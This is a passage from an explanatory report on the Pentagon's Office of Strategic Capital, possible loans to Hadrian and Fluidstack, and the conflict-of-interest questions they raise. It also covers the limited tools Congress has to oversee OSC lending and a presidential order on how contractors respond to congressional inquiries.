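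Former defense officials raised another objection, which would apply whoever owned Hadrian. The Pentagon would lend the company money to expand and then presumably buy its products, giving it the income to repay the loan. Officials choosing between suppliers might favor Hadrian to protect the government's loan.

Fluidstack sells mainly to private customers, so the same circle wouldn't arise unless the Pentagon became a major buyer. But the government's decisions could affect repayment. For example, strict Energy Department rules on foreign electrical equipment could bring Fluidstack's factory more orders, while further action against Anthropic, Fluidstack's main customer, could make repayment harder. As Fluidstack's lender, the government would have a financial interest in both decisions.

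### What Congress can check

Most of the formal checks on OSC give information to congressional committees, often after the office has already acted.

| Check | When it applies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the defense committees | Within 30 days after OSC uses a loan or guarantee | Comes after the decision, and apparently not required for a conditional commitment |
| Annual report on lending | By the first Monday in February | Covers the previous fiscal year, and OSC doesn't have to publish it |
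| Inspector general's review and audit | Fees from fiscal 2026 and 2027 | Covers the fees OSC charges, not its choice of borrowers |
| Term sheets for past deals | Within 30 days, if a Senate proposal becomes law | Covers only earlier loans and investments |

OSC would not have to describe a Fluidstack loan signed this December in its annual report until February 2028, because fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. There is also no public database of OSC's loans, though the Congressional Research Service lists one as an option for Congress to consider.

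The 30-day notice would come sooner, but by then the law would already presume that the signed agreement met the 80% rule. Lawmakers would have reason to ask about the rule before then because, according to Mondaq, when OSC opened its first round, it generally did not expect the rule to restrict individual projects.

In its report on the fiscal 2027 defense bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee warns of a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption" and calls for clearer ethics rules for officials who handle loans and equity stakes, according to the Cato Institute. The committee also wants an oversight board and regular briefings on equity investments, Defense One reports. But it reportedly rejected an amendment that would have barred stakes in businesses tied to the president, his family or his cabinet, according to Reason.

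Democrats have sent several letters, with limited results. In January, Senators Warren, Andy Kim and Richard Blumenthal asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether conflicts of interest had affected loans and contracts to companies linked to Trump Jr. (Warren (2026)). Egan (2026) noted in *Democratic senators sound the alarm on Pentagon backing firms* that the senators did not allege that Trump Jr. or 1789 had broken any law. ProPublica found that the Pentagon explained its rules on employees' financial interests in its reply, but not how it had chosen Vulcan.

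In June, five Democratic lawmakers asked the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, about Navarro's role and gave her until the 16th to answer. They also brought up federal support for PsiQuantum, another company backed by 1789, according to Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (*Warren, Lawmakers Slam White House After Reports of “Egregious Corruption”*, 2026). OSC announced its conditional commitment to PsiQuantum four months later. No public evidence shows that the connection influenced the decision.

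Letters from the minority party have little force, and House Republicans blocked an attempt to subpoena Trump Jr. over Vulcan. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas through the committees they lead when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Representative Jamie Raskin, who is likely to chair the House Judiciary Committee, has already asked Hadrian and three other companies linked to 1789 for records. Bill Burck, a lawyer for 1789, said the firm had told Raskin in September about flaws and factual errors in his account, according to IBTimes UK's *Defence Contractor Secured Up to $980M in Military Deals* (2026).

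The White House has prepared for these inquiries. On 20 November, President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House and their contracting agencies when Congress asks about their work for or communications with the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026). A company that refuses could lose its contracts.

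Lawyers have told clients that the order does not override congressional subpoenas, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions*. But the order sets no deadline for the White House to respond, so it could delay an investigation for months. Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) warns that contractors could face conflicting demands from Congress and the White House. It is unclear whether an OSC loan alone would bring Fluidstack under the order, because the company would be borrowing from the government rather than selling to it.

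Congress also controls OSC's future funding. The Pentagon hoped to get its extra $20 billion for loan subsidies through the Senate with Republican votes alone, but Republicans will lose their majority in January. Defense Daily reported that Hegseth has said he will keep pushing for the wider $350 billion package whatever the election result. Unless the package passes before 3 January, he will need Democratic votes.
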